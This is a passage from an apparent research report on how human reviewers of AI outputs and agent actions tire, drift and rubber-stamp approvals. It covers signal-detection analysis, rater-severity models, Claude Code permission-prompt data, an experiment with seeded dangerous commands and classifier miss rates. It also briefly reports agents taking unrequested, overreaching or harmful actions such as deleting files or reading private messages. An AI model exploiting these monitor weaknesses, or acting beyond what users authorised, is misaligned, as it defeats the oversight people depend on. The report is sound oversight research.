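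"Recall" is ambiguous here. In machine learning, it is the share of the bad cases that someone finds, but in breast screening, to recall a woman is to call her back for more tests. If the readers merely called back fewer women, the curve would match the English results and might be harmless, but it would be a serious loss if they found fewer of the women who needed calling back.

The curve comes from Cowley and Gale (1997), *Time-of-day effects on mammographic film reading performance*. They used data from a national scheme in which British readers test themselves on a set of mammograms, and reported that performance falls after 70 or 80 minutes. In *How much is enough?*, Scott and Gale describe the scheme as it was in 2007. One of its scores was "Correct Recall", which they describe as a measure of sensitivity, meaning the hit rate. Zhang and colleagues also label their curve the "correct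 recall rate", so the 78% and 66% are almost certainly hit rates. That would mean readers went from missing 22% of the women they should have called back to missing 34%.

That is still not quite the same as the share of cancers found. The scheme had a separate score for malignancies, and in 2007 its standard for who should have been called back was based partly on the majority opinion of all participating readers.

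The fall in the hit rate also doesn't show that readers became worse at telling abnormal mammograms from normal ones, because they may only have become less willing to call one abnormal. According to the 2014 re-analysis, Cowley and Gale saw a trend towards more misses and fewer false alarms, and their statistical test showed only that performance wasn't the same throughout. If the false alarm rate fell from 20% to 11% as the hit rate fell from 78% to 66%, for example, d′ would have stayed at about 1.6, and the whole decline would be a change in criterion. The test set also contained far more cancer than real screening does (about a third of the cases, compared with around 1% of the women in the English study), and the readers knew it was a test.

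The curve is evidence that long sessions can lead readers to miss more, but it is a poor basis for estimating how quickly experts tire at work. The fall from 78% to 66% is a relative fall of 15%. In the English study, with real patients, the comparable change over 100 cases was somewhere between an 11% relative fall and a slight rise.

### Rare targets

People can also become much worse at catching bad items because those items are rare, even if load doesn't increase. A criterion shift as large as the 1.8 standard deviations that Caruso and colleagues found would have a large effect.

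Suppose our reviewer has a d′ of 2.1 and checks 1,000 changes, of which ten are bad. With a neutral criterion of 0, and then with a criterion of 1.8, we would expect:

| Criterion | Bad changes caught | Good changes held up | Decisions that were right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 8.5 of 10 | 145 of 990 | 85% |
| 1.8 | 2.3 of 10 | 2 of 990 | 99% |

Her overall accuracy rises by 14 points even though she now misses most of the bad changes. On a dashboard that showed only the last column, the second row would look like a large improvement. Anyone who asks whether load affects accuracy therefore has to say which kind of accuracy they mean.

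Wolfe and his colleagues offer an explanation for this, which Taylor-Phillips and colleagues use in their 2014 and 2024 papers. The person searching compares one suspicious spot after another with a threshold for reporting it, and eventually gives up if none meets it. When targets are rare, people demand more evidence before they report anything and give up sooner. A code reviewer would therefore read fewer lines and dismiss more of the odd-looking ones.

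Giving up sooner should also feel easier. If our reviewer gradually learns that her agent is nearly always right, she may spend less effort on each change, report a lower workload and catch fewer errors, all at once. (Nobody seems to have measured workload ratings and the effect of rarity together in this kind of work, so this is a prediction.)

The rarity of targets might also explain part of what looks like fatigue. The 2014 re-analysis describes an experiment in which novices searched images of baggage. They missed more targets as the session went on when only 2% of bags contained one, but not when targets were common. Both groups had been working for longer by the end, but only the first had been learning that most bags contained no target. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think something similar happened to the English mammogram readers, whose willingness to call women back partly recovered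 after a break.

Rarity doesn't always affect accuracy. One radiology study varied the share of abnormal chest X-rays between 2% and 28% and found no effect on the detection of abnormalities. It didn't test rates below 2%, though, and overseers of a good AI system may well see fewer bad items than that.

### Deadlines and volume

Deadlines and volume are closer to what most people mean by a heavy load, and there is less good evidence about them.

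The largest studies again come from radiology. *Fatigue in radiology* (Taylor-Phillips and Stinton, 2019) describes an analysis by Hanna and colleagues of more than 2.9 million examinations. Major discrepancies, which are serious disagreements about what an image shows, were more common with longer shifts and higher volumes of work. In a smaller study of ten trainee radiologists who worked more than ten hours in a row, about 2% of reports from the last two hours of a shift had a major discrepancy, compared with 1% earlier.

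These results point in the expected direction, but the radiologists were not randomly assigned to busy and quiet days. A day with many patients may also have many complicated ones. The person who checks the reports could also be overloaded that day, and might then find fewer discrepancies than there were.

The period over which someone counts the work also matters. Scott and Gale compared 451 British mammogram readers on a test set and found that those who read more than 400 cases a week detected more cancers than those who read fewer than 100. This doesn't show that a heavy load helps, because people who read a lot also get a lot of practice, and weekly volume no longer predicted performance once Scott and Gale accounted for years of experience. The same could happen in a code review team, where the person who reviews the most changes is often the one who knows the code best. Comparing her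 with a slower colleague doesn't show how well she would review twice as many.

The obvious experiment would be to give people different amounts of time to judge the same AI outputs, and measure both their load and their mistakes. None of the studies of raters and agent supervisors described above did this.

An experiment on time limits wouldn't be hard to run. Reviewers could judge changes of similar length under limits of 20, 40, 80 and 160 seconds, in random order, with seeded errors and a task that has them respond to signals throughout. The longest limit would show whether people become careless when they have more time than they need, and the shortest would show whether accuracy suddenly collapses. If reviewers made more mistakes at 20 seconds but didn't respond more slowly to the signals, the cause would probably be too little time to read the change, rather than reading it taking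 too much mental capacity. The remedy would then be more time, and a simpler screen might not help.

Without a deadline, a higher load can slow reviewers down without making them less accurate. Suppose a reviewer takes eight minutes on a difficult change instead of four and catches the same share of errors. She is just as accurate, but she reviews half as many changes. If her manager then sets a quota based on the easy changes, she has to spend four minutes less reading each difficult one and may miss more errors. Whether load reduces accuracy can therefore depend as much on the quota as on the reviewer.

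### Aids that change the load

A higher load does not always make judgments less accurate, so a tool that makes oversight easier does not necessarily make it better. The best-known experiment on this question came close to finding that making oversight easier makes it worse.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested ways of making people think for themselves before they relied on AI advice. In one version, people had to make their own decision before they saw the AI's suggestion. These designs reduced over-reliance (following the AI when it is wrong) compared with showing people the advice and an explanation. But people found them harder to use and liked them less. Choosing the design with the lowest workload score would probably have led people to accept more of the AI's mistakes.

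Extra load helps when the effort goes into checking the AI's answer, but not when it comes from something like a blurry screen. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) proposes that people weigh the effort of checking the AI against what they stand to gain, so an explanation reduces over-reliance when it makes checking easier. If following the explanation takes as much effort as solving the original problem, people have no more reason to check than they had without it.

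Suppose 5% of an agent's changes are bad, and a reviewer later spends an hour repairing each bad change she approves. If her checks always find the fault, each one saves her an average of 0.05 × 60 = 3 minutes of repairs. She loses time overall if a proper check takes four minutes, but saves time if the agent points to the two lines that matter and the check takes one minute. A three-page justification that takes five minutes to read would leave her worse off than checking without it.

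This example also shows how a reviewer can behave sensibly and still be a bad safeguard. If a bad change wastes an hour of her time but two days (16 working hours) of her company's, each four-minute check saves the company 48 minutes on average, so the company should want her to do it. She has no reason to unless the company counts careful reviews as part of her job. If the agent improves until only 1% of its changes are bad, a check saves her 36 seconds on average, so even the one-minute version is no longer worth her time. People don't do this calculation explicitly, and most of them care about more than their own time, but it predicts that they will check less as the AI gets better, as does the research on rare targets.

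The recent tool studies described earlier had mixed results. SQLsynth lowered people's load and made their work more accurate, while AgentStepper lowered the effort people reported on the 14 questions but hardly changed their scores.

Neither is a clean test, since each tool changed the task as well as the load. In a clean test, the AI would make mistakes known to the researchers, who would give some people help that makes checking easier and others help that only makes approving easier, then count how many mistakes each group catches. Both kinds of help would probably lower the NASA-TLX score.

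A lower workload score is therefore not by itself evidence of better oversight. The score may have dropped only because bad items have become rare and the reviewer has stopped looking for them, so a team still has to check her decisions with seeded items.

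## Do raters' standards drift as they work?

The English mammogram readers became more reluctant to call women back as a session went on, and people who score AI outputs may also change their standards. Suppose five answers deserve scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and our reviewer gives them exactly those scores on Monday. On Friday she might give them:

- 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4, if she has become more severe
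- 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4, if she has started to avoid the ends of the scale
- 2, 1, 4, 3 and 5 in the morning and 1, 3, 2, 5 and 4 in the afternoon, if she has become less consistent

Her scores are less accurate in all three cases, but the remedies differ. If she is consistently a point too harsh, a developer can add the point back and recover most of the original scores. If she scores inconsistently, the developer can only recover the lost ranking by collecting more ratings.

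Wolfe, Moulder and Myford (2001), in *Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)*, used simulated ratings to test whether statistical methods can identify raters who drift. The methods were fairly good at detecting moderate or large changes in severity and in use of the scale. They had a better than even chance of detecting practice, which makes ratings more accurate, or fatigue, which makes them less accurate, only when the effects were very large. Finding no fatigue in ordinary scores is therefore weak evidence that there was none.

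### Putting a number on severity

Exam researchers often describe raters with the many-facet Rasch model. It treats a score as the result of several quantities on a common scale:

ln(P_k / P_k−1) = quality − item difficulty − rater severity − threshold_k

P_k is the probability that the rater gives a score of k, and P_k−1 is the probability of the next lower score. The threshold is how hard it is to get from one score to the next. In an exam, the item is the question and the quality is the candidate's ability. For AI outputs, the item could be a criterion such as factual accuracy, which may be harder to score well on than fluency.

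In the basic model, each rater has one severity for all their ratings. *Cognitive Diagnostic Models for Rater Effects* calls this too restrictive, because real raters fluctuate. To allow for drift, researchers give each rater a separate severity for each hour or day.

Suppose our reviewer marks answers as pass or fail, with the difficulty and threshold both at zero. During the day her severity rises from 0 to 0.5.

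| Quality of the answer | Chance of a pass, severity 0 | Chance of a pass, severity 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (borderline) | 50% | 38% |
| 1 (fairly good) | 73% | 62% |
| 3 (clearly good) | 95% | 92% |

The shift multiplies every answer's odds of passing by e^−0.5, or about 0.61. But the chance of passing falls by 12 percentage points for a borderline answer and only 3 for a clearly good one, so seeded items that are obviously good or bad would hardly reveal this drift.

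Estimating severity for every hour separately doesn't work well with little data. If she marks 20 answers an hour and passes about 70% of them, each hourly estimate has a standard error of about 0.5, as large as the drift in the example. She would seem to change her standards constantly even if they never moved. One remedy is to link each period to the one before:

severity at time t ~ Normal(severity at time t − 1, σ)

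This means a rater's severity in each period is probably close to what it was in the last. Each rater has their own σ, which is small if their standards are steady and large if they drift. A single odd hour therefore has little effect on the estimated severity, but several harsh hours in a row have more. The model suits gradual drift better than a sudden change, such as one caused by new guidelines, which it would partly smooth away.

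Neither version can distinguish a rater becoming harsher from the answers becoming worse using her scores alone, because a rise of 0.5 in severity and a fall of 0.5 in quality give exactly the same odds. Other people's scores for the same answers usually resolve this, but not if everyone drifts together. To detect shared drift, a team needs answers whose quality it already knows.

### Shorter sessions for exam raters

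*A study on the impact of fatigue on human raters* covered 72 people who scored about 14,000 recordings from the speaking section of TOEFL, a test of English. Of these recordings, 5,446 already had a "true" score. The raters worked under four conditions, which differed in how long they scored each day and how long they worked without a break.

Accuracy was high overall. On average, raters with shorter shifts or sessions got more done and were more accurate and consistent than those with longer ones. The most accurate and consistent raters worked a six-hour shift split into three two-hour sessions.

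This is good evidence about people who rate AI systems, because scoring spoken answers against a guide is similar to scoring a chatbot's answers. But each condition had only about 18 people on average, so differences between people may explain part of the result. Comparing conditions also doesn't show when the raters on long shifts became less accurate. They may have tired in the afternoon, or they may have saved their energy from the first hour because they knew the day would be long.

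### Long runs of the same label

In most annotation projects, few items have a known correct answer, so researchers look for signs of drift in the labels. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students label the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Agreement fell from 0.92 in the first of seven batches to 0.60 in the last, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average run of identical labels also grew, from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches, although the increase was consistent for only two of the students. The researchers take the longer runs as a sign that people were labelling automatically.

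Run length also depends on how common each label is. If labels come in random order, the average run is 1 / (1 − S), where S is the sum of the squared shares of the labels. The released dataset is about 43% neutral, 42% negative and 15% positive, which gives an average run of 1.6 labels. If one batch were 62% neutral, 28% negative and 10% positive, the average would be 1.9 labels even if no rater had stopped paying attention. A team that monitors runs should therefore shuffle each person's labels and check whether the real runs are longer than the shuffled ones.

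Speed doesn't explain the fall in agreement. The students sped up most between the first two batches, when agreement was stable. Agreement dropped most between the fourth and fifth (from 0.82 to 0.64), after their speed had levelled off. Longer tweets caused hardly any more disagreement than short ones.

The best predictor of agreement was how far apart in time the students labelled a tweet. Agreement was 0.98 for the 901 tweets that all three labelled within a minute of each other, and 0.65 for those with more than a day between the first label and the last. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who work at the same time have similar energy and interpret borderline cases similarly. The students may also have sat together and talked, although the researchers describe their work as independent. Three people working separately would soon be on different tweets, so they would be unlikely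 to label the same one within a minute of each other so often. If they did talk, their early agreement was artificially high, and part of the later fall was not drift. The later batches also coincided with deadlines and the end of the semester, when the students spread their work over more days.

### What happens within a session

Group averages can hide large changes in individuals. CIFAR-10H is a dataset in which 2,571 crowdworkers each sorted 200 small photographs into ten categories, such as cats and ships. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) compared each person's accuracy on the first hundred photographs with their accuracy on the second hundred. Only 18 people's accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points, nine of whom had passed the dataset's attention checks.

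If everyone had kept a constant accuracy of 94.9%, the average for the dataset, chance would have produced one or two falls that large. Less accurate people's scores vary more, so chance may account for several of the 18. Counting the people who improved by more than ten points would help estimate how many.

Mou and colleagues describe three of the 18 in detail, and none declined steadily. One was nearly perfect for about 120 photographs and then became much worse. Another's accuracy fell to about 15% around photographs 100 to 120, not far above the 10% expected from guessing, and then recovered. The third improved at first, stayed nearly perfect for most of the session, declined in the second half and partly recovered.

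The researchers could see these lapses because every photograph had a known answer. In ordinary work, a lapse of 20 items is easy to miss. If 2% of items are seeded at random with known answers, about two-thirds of such lapses will contain none of them.

Liao, Klugmann and colleagues (2025), in *Minority Reports*, found a smoother pattern over several hours. They analysed about 1.04 million answers from 94 professional annotators to questions about objects in street scenes, such as whether an object was a human being. After adjusting for the annotator, the image, the question and the day, they estimated that the odds of an annotator disagreeing with the majority fell for about the first 1.6 hours of continuous work, to 39% below their starting level, and then rose. The odds were back at their starting level after 3.2 hours and nearly twice that level after four.

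We would expect this if people warm up before they tire. It also means that comparing the first and fourth hours would understate how much people worsened after their best point. The exact times are uncertain because Liao and colleagues fitted a quadratic curve, which must eventually turn upwards once it starts to flatten. The pattern was not significant in their full analysis of a second dataset with 18 annotators. The annotators also chose their own hours and averaged 0.9 seconds per answer, so the times are a poor guide to how long someone can read AI responses.

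### Hidden repeats

Another way to measure drift, which doesn't require a right answer, is to show people the same item twice without telling them. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) did this in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, a study of the phrase "rather than" in research papers. Two of them labelled 1,000 uses of the phrase, mainly as annoying or legitimate, without knowing which paper each came from. In each of two batches, 40 early items came up again later.

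One annotator gave the same label to 61 of the 80 repeats and the other to 67. The changes showed no clear trend. The first annotator changed three labels to "annoying" and four from it. The second changed two to "annoying" and none from it.

The repeats suggest little drift within a batch, but they couldn't detect a change between batches, because each repeat was in the same batch as its original. The second annotator found 5.6% of the 2026 uses annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which they labelled on a different day. The trend over all the items was not quite significant (p = 0.07). The first annotator's rate was the same in both batches but rose from about 12% to 18% in a later set, and this annotator reported becoming more sensitive to the phrase. A team that wants to detect changes over months would need to space its repeats that far apart.

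How often people repeat their own labels depends a great deal on the task. *Correction as Annotation* (2026) reports over 99% agreement when one person gave grammatical labels to medieval Latin texts twice, weeks or months apart. The texts are formulaic, and the paper treats the figure as an upper limit. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, describes an expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled each segment's role in the story. Months later, the expert divided the myths in much the same places but gave the segments different labels. Checking whether an AI answer follows a formatting rule is more like the Latin task, and judging whether it is helpful is more like labelling the myths.

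The way researchers count agreement can also hide drift. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of AI responses on five-point scales, and every repeated rating was within one point of the original. That is a lenient test, since ratings from different people were also within one point of each other about 80% of the time. A rater who had become exactly one point more severe would pass it on every item. The average change, counting rises as positive and falls as negative, would show that shift.

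### Is it fatigue?

If our reviewer scores the same answer differently on Friday, her standards may have changed because she is tired or has learned something. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labelled techniques of social influence, then labelled the same items again after a long annotation task. They had become faster, but their agreement with their own earlier labels averaged only 0.44, where 1 is perfect. Agreement between experts rose slightly, from 0.383 to 0.405, while agreement between non-experts hardly changed. According to the paper, perfect agreement with their earlier labels would have ruled out any improvement. Some of the changed labels may therefore have been corrections.

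Average scores can also fall for reasons outside the rater. The guidelines may have changed, the queue may contain more difficult prompts, or a new AI model may be producing the answers. Repeating some old answers helps to separate these causes:

| Cause | Scores for repeated old answers | Further check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fatigue | Change late in a session | See whether they recover after a break |
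| Practice | Change gradually and stay changed | Use known answers to see whether accuracy improved |
| New guidelines | Change for all raters from the same date | Have some raters use the old guidelines for another week |
| Different mix of items | Stay the same | Compare scores within each type of item |
| New AI model | Stay the same | Mix both models' answers to the same prompts |

The last two rows assume that people judge each answer by itself. But a reviewer who has spent a month reading a better model's answers may start to score the old model's answers lower because the better answers have raised her standard. Zamaraeva and colleagues kept some older papers in their second batch partly to guard against a similar shift.

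Each rater should get the items in a different random order, so that the difficult ones don't all fall at the end of everyone's day. If raters take breaks whenever they feel tired, a comparison of scores before and after breaks will include only the sessions that tired them. A team could instead assign breaks at random, after one hour in some sessions and two hours in others. If scores move back toward their earlier level after the break in both groups, fatigue is a likely cause, because the effects of practice should remain.

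Radiology provides some evidence of recovery. Mou and colleagues describe a study by Vosshenrich and colleagues (2021) of 117,402 reports that trainee radiologists drafted and senior staff corrected. The drafts became less similar to the final reports as the working day went on. Similarity rose temporarily around midday, but this recovery was weaker towards the end of the week. Fatigue would explain these patterns, but so might changes in the cases or in how thoroughly senior staff edited at different times of day.

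Hidden repeats take up a lot of rating time. For answers that pass 73% of the time, a team would need nearly 300 repeats for an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the pass rate to 62%. Ten raters could supply 30 each, which would be enough to detect drift in the group but not to identify which raters had drifted.

### Drift in preference data

There is very little direct evidence about drift in preference annotation for RLHF. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists annotator drift among the common errors in preference data and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits, but this doesn't show how large the problem is. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) notes that drift is usually hard to measure because the right answers aren't known. The contradictory ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues found would be evidence of drift only if they moved in a consistent direction over time.

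A change in severity should matter less when raters choose between two responses than when they score one. RLHF usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the choice depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If a rater becomes half a point harsher, the scores of both responses fall by half a point and her probability of choosing either one stays the same. Drift affects her choices if it changes what she rewards. Suppose responses A and B are equally good but A is shorter, and late in the day she values A half a point more because it is quicker to read. Her chance of choosing A rises from 50% to 62%.

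The average returns to 50% if other raters lean towards longer responses by the same amount, but it stays at 62% if the whole team tires in the same way, however many people rate the pair. Measured agreement between the raters may even rise. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make this argument about stress and distress. They suggest, for example, that people who label harmful content may still be strained when they switch to choosing between responses. They present this as a hypothesis and propose ways to test it, but they have not measured any raters.

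According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, the available datasets often have timestamps but don't reliably identify the raters. They also usually lack information on time on task, breaks, workload and which items each rater had already seen. With timestamps and rater identities, researchers could roughly reconstruct each session and check whether a preference for short responses grew during it, but they would also need to know that the items came in random order.

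*Pref-GUIDE* (2025) is a method for training an AI agent on scores that a person gives while watching it act. It assumes that the person's standards drift, so it compares scores only within groups of ten, which cover about five seconds, and treats very small differences as ties. A developer could similarly compare ratings of AI responses only when the same person gave them in the same hour. This would remove most of the effect of a rater slowly becoming stricter or more lenient, but it would not correct for a growing preference for short answers.

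To measure drift, raters would have to choose between the same pairs of responses early in one session and late in another. Some raters should see the pairs late in their first session and early in their second, and the others should do the reverse. The two responses in each pair should swap places on the screen the second time, so that raters are less likely to recognise them. A company that employs raters could arrange this easily, because it already decides what each person sees and when.

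## When does approval become rubber-stamping, and how can it be detected?

Rubber-stamping means approving requests without the scrutiny that would reveal a bad one. A reviewer who does this approves good and bad requests at similar rates. An approval rate alone can't distinguish a careful reviewer from a careless one, although people often cite high rates as evidence of rubber-stamping.

### Why a high approval rate proves little

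If 1% of an agent's requests are bad, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them. Here is what might happen to 1,000 requests:

| Reviewer | Bad requests | Bad requests rejected | Good requests rejected | Approval rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect, with a fairly safe agent | 30 | 30 | 0 | 97% |
| Rejects 3% at random, same agent | 30 | 1 | 29 | 97% |
| Perfect, with a safer agent | 10 | 10 | 0 | 99% |

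Early in 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The share they rejected had more than halved, from 7% to 3%. Users may have become less careful, but Claude may also have started to request fewer bad actions.

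When Claude presents a plan for approval, however, users reject it 39% of the time. Anthropic contrasts this with the approval rate for commands, which it takes as a sign that many users approve by reflex. The contrast does show that users are willing to say no to Claude. But people can reject a safe plan because they prefer a different approach, and once they have approved a plan, most of the commands that carry it out should be acceptable. Even a careful reviewer would therefore reject more plans than commands, and nobody knows whether that reviewer would reject 3% of the commands or 10%.

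Approval rates also leave out the most complete form of rubber-stamping, which is setting the tool to act without asking. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered programs such as Python, which can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

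### One dangerous command each

A better test is to show people a bad request and see what they do. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers, who were told they were joining a coding study. They worked in a test environment and approved an AI agent's requests. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what.

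Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked the command. With a sample this large, the margin of error runs from about 11.5% to 15.7%. Auto mode, in which an AI classifier checks the agent's actions instead of a person, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the testers and the classifier disagreed, which is enough to fill in the rest:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
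| --- | --- | --- |
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers blocked 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. The commands that the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to spot too. If the testers had checked only the commands that the classifier allowed, and had behaved the same way, they would have stopped just six more commands.

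In an Anthropic experiment, testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This doesn't establish that the prompts wore them out, because Anthropic doesn't say that it randomly assigned people to long and short sessions, or to early and late dangerous commands. Someone who clicks without reading may well reach the fiftieth prompt sooner than someone who reads. Suppose careful testers always block 25% of dangerous commands and hurried ones always block 3%. If 64% of the people tested early are careful but only 9% of those tested late are, the block rate falls from 17% to 5% even though no one's behavior changes.

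Even if individual testers changed, they may have lost either the ability to recognize dangerous commands or the inclination to reject them. Telling the two apart requires knowing how many harmless prompts they rejected, which Anthropic doesn't report. Suppose they rejected 3% of harmless prompts early in a session, giving them a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.9. If they still rejected 3% after 50 prompts, d′ would have dropped to 0.2, and they could hardly tell a dangerous command from a harmless one. But if they rejected only 0.5% by then, d′ would still be 0.9, and the whole decline would come from a change in criterion, meaning they had become less willing to reject prompts.

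The testers also had nothing of their own to lose. A developer who would refuse to delete a company's database might reasonably approve the same command in someone else's sandbox. But people who know they are being evaluated may try harder than usual. Anthropic was also testing its own product shortly before making it the default, though the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too wide for a small bias to explain.

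The main limitation for this report is that nobody measured the testers' cognitive load, either by asking them to rate their workload or by giving them a secondary task. The experiment is good evidence that people in this setting missed dangerous commands, but it can't show that overload was the cause.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose the mode themselves and may have kept manual approval for riskier work, and an AI model graded the harm. Anthropic's earlier article reported that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised, and warned against substituting it for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

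### Counting both kinds of error

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) measured rejections of good requests as well as bad ones. Participants from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, such as answering emails and booking a ride to the airport. Eleven actions were necessary for the day's tasks, and seven went too far, for instance by reading private messages or buying a lounge pass nobody had requested.

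In Yan's simulation, one group of 34 people had to approve or deny every action. They blocked 59.6% of the actions that went too far and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.8. Their approval rate of about 73% isn't comparable to the 97% for Claude Code, because 39% of the requests in the simulation went too far, and people are more willing to report bad items when these are common.

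These participants spent an average of 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each. That was evidently enough time for some real scrutiny when the screen described each action in plain language, but the result is weaker evidence about whether eight seconds is enough to review a long shell command.

A second group of 35 people first set standing rules for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something and reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. They then saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that saw every prompt. If the number of prompts were what makes people careless, the second group should have approved a smaller share.

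This comparison has weaknesses. The rules determined which prompts people saw, and Yan later recruited extra participants only for the group with rules. Some people may also have welcomed actions outside the task. Of those who reviewed each action individually, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, while 21% let it post publicly that they were travelling. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people will pay more attention to prompts if they see fewer of them. Participants in all the groups reported feeling a high degree of control, so asking whether they felt in charge wouldn't have revealed the difference.

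### Four causes that look alike

Suppose our reviewer approves a command that deletes a table of customer records. There are at least four explanations:

- Habituation. She has seen the same approval box so many times that she no longer reads it.
- Overload. She is trying to follow five other agents and has no capacity left to work out what the command does.
- Trust. She assumes the agent is right because it usually is. Researchers call it automation bias when people accept a system's suggestion even though it is wrong, and complacency when they stop monitoring a system closely.
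- A reasonable judgment. Most of the requests she gets are harmless or easy to undo, so checking each one isn't worth her time.

All four produce quick approvals and a high approval rate. To separate them, a team could seed bad requests and vary one thing at a time at random:

| Possible cause | What to vary | Result that would support it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Habituation | The look of the prompt, with the same information in it | She catches more bad requests when the prompt looks unfamiliar |
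| Overload | The amount of other work, with a detection task running | She catches fewer when busy, and also responds more slowly to the signals |
| Trust | Whether the request comes from an agent with a good record or a new one | She catches more of the new agent's bad requests |
| Reasonable judgment | How much damage the request could do | She catches nearly all the dangerous ones and misses only minor ones |

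Several of these can be true at once. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites earlier research in which people monitored automation less closely when they were busy with other tasks, so overload may lead to complacency. Trust and reasonable judgment also overlap, since it makes sense to spend less time checking a reliable agent. The difference is whether the reviewer still slows down when a mistake would be serious.

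Developers' own accounts contain hints of all four. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (*Let the Agent Do It?*, 2026) interviewed 18 practitioners who use AI agents, then surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. A third of the 107 said they had become less careful over time, which fits both habituation and growing trust. One interviewee said there was "no way" to go through all the requests, which sounds more like overload. But 77% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than other requests, and 82% said they were more likely to grant a request in an isolated environment. If these self-reports match what people do, they suggest judgment.

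About 21% said they approved by default. Salerno and colleagues warn designers that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. A tool that learns to stop requesting approval for whatever its user always approves could make a careless habit permanent.

Telling people about the dangers may not make them review more closely. In the survey of 203 developers, those who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than the others. They may have been heavier users who had heard about more incidents and had also developed a habit of approving quickly.

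A request can also be impossible to judge from what is on the screen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both). A request to run a Python setup script, for example, looks routine, but the script may contain any commands. The reports only cover cases that went wrong, so they don't show how often automatic approval causes harm. A team that finds its reviewers missing seeded requests should first check whether someone with plenty of time could have spotted them from the same prompt.

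### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

If people were simply giving up on oversight as they got used to an agent, we would expect them to intervene less in every way. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found something more complicated. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run with every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. (A turn is a stretch of work that ends when Claude finishes, asks something or is interrupted.)

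Anthropic suggests that people move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, so a fall in manual approvals isn't proof of neglect. However, experienced users may also give Claude harder tasks that need more guidance. Claude Code used to require manual approval by default, so part of the rise in automatic approval may come from people discovering the setting. Anyone who reaches 750 sessions within a few months was probably unusual to begin with.

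Claude itself classified the reasons for a sample of 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, people were supplying missing technical context or corrections, and in 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Stopping a dangerous action wasn't among the five most common reasons, although some of the corrections may have done so. Because an interruption comes after the work has started, it can prevent an hour of misguided coding but probably not a file deletion that takes a tenth of a second.

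This matters less if most mistakes can be undone. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public programming interface appeared irreversible. For the rest, letting the agent proceed and correcting it later may be a sensible use of a person's time. But the interruption rate has the same weakness as the approval rate, because nobody knows how many turns people should have interrupted.

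### Overridden medical alerts

Doctors have had a similar problem for much longer. When they prescribe a drug or open a patient's record, software may warn them about a dangerous combination or remind them that a vaccination is due. They override between 49% and 96% of alerts, according to research cited in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017). The usual explanation is "alert fatigue". Carelessness here means dismissing a warning, whereas for an overseer it means approving a request, but both people are clicking a box away to get on with their work.

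Ancker and colleagues tested two versions of the explanation. If clinicians are overloaded, those with more work, more complicated work or more uninformative alerts should accept fewer alerts. If they become desensitised (much the same as habituation), they should respond well to a new alert at first and then less and less. The data came from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, who received about 1.27 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts over three and a half years.

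| Possible predictor | Effect on acceptance of reminders |
| --- | --- |
| More patients or visits a year | No clear effect |
| One more reminder per visit | 30% lower |
| Share of repeated reminders 5 percentage points higher | 10% lower |
| More time since a new reminder was introduced | No consistent decline |

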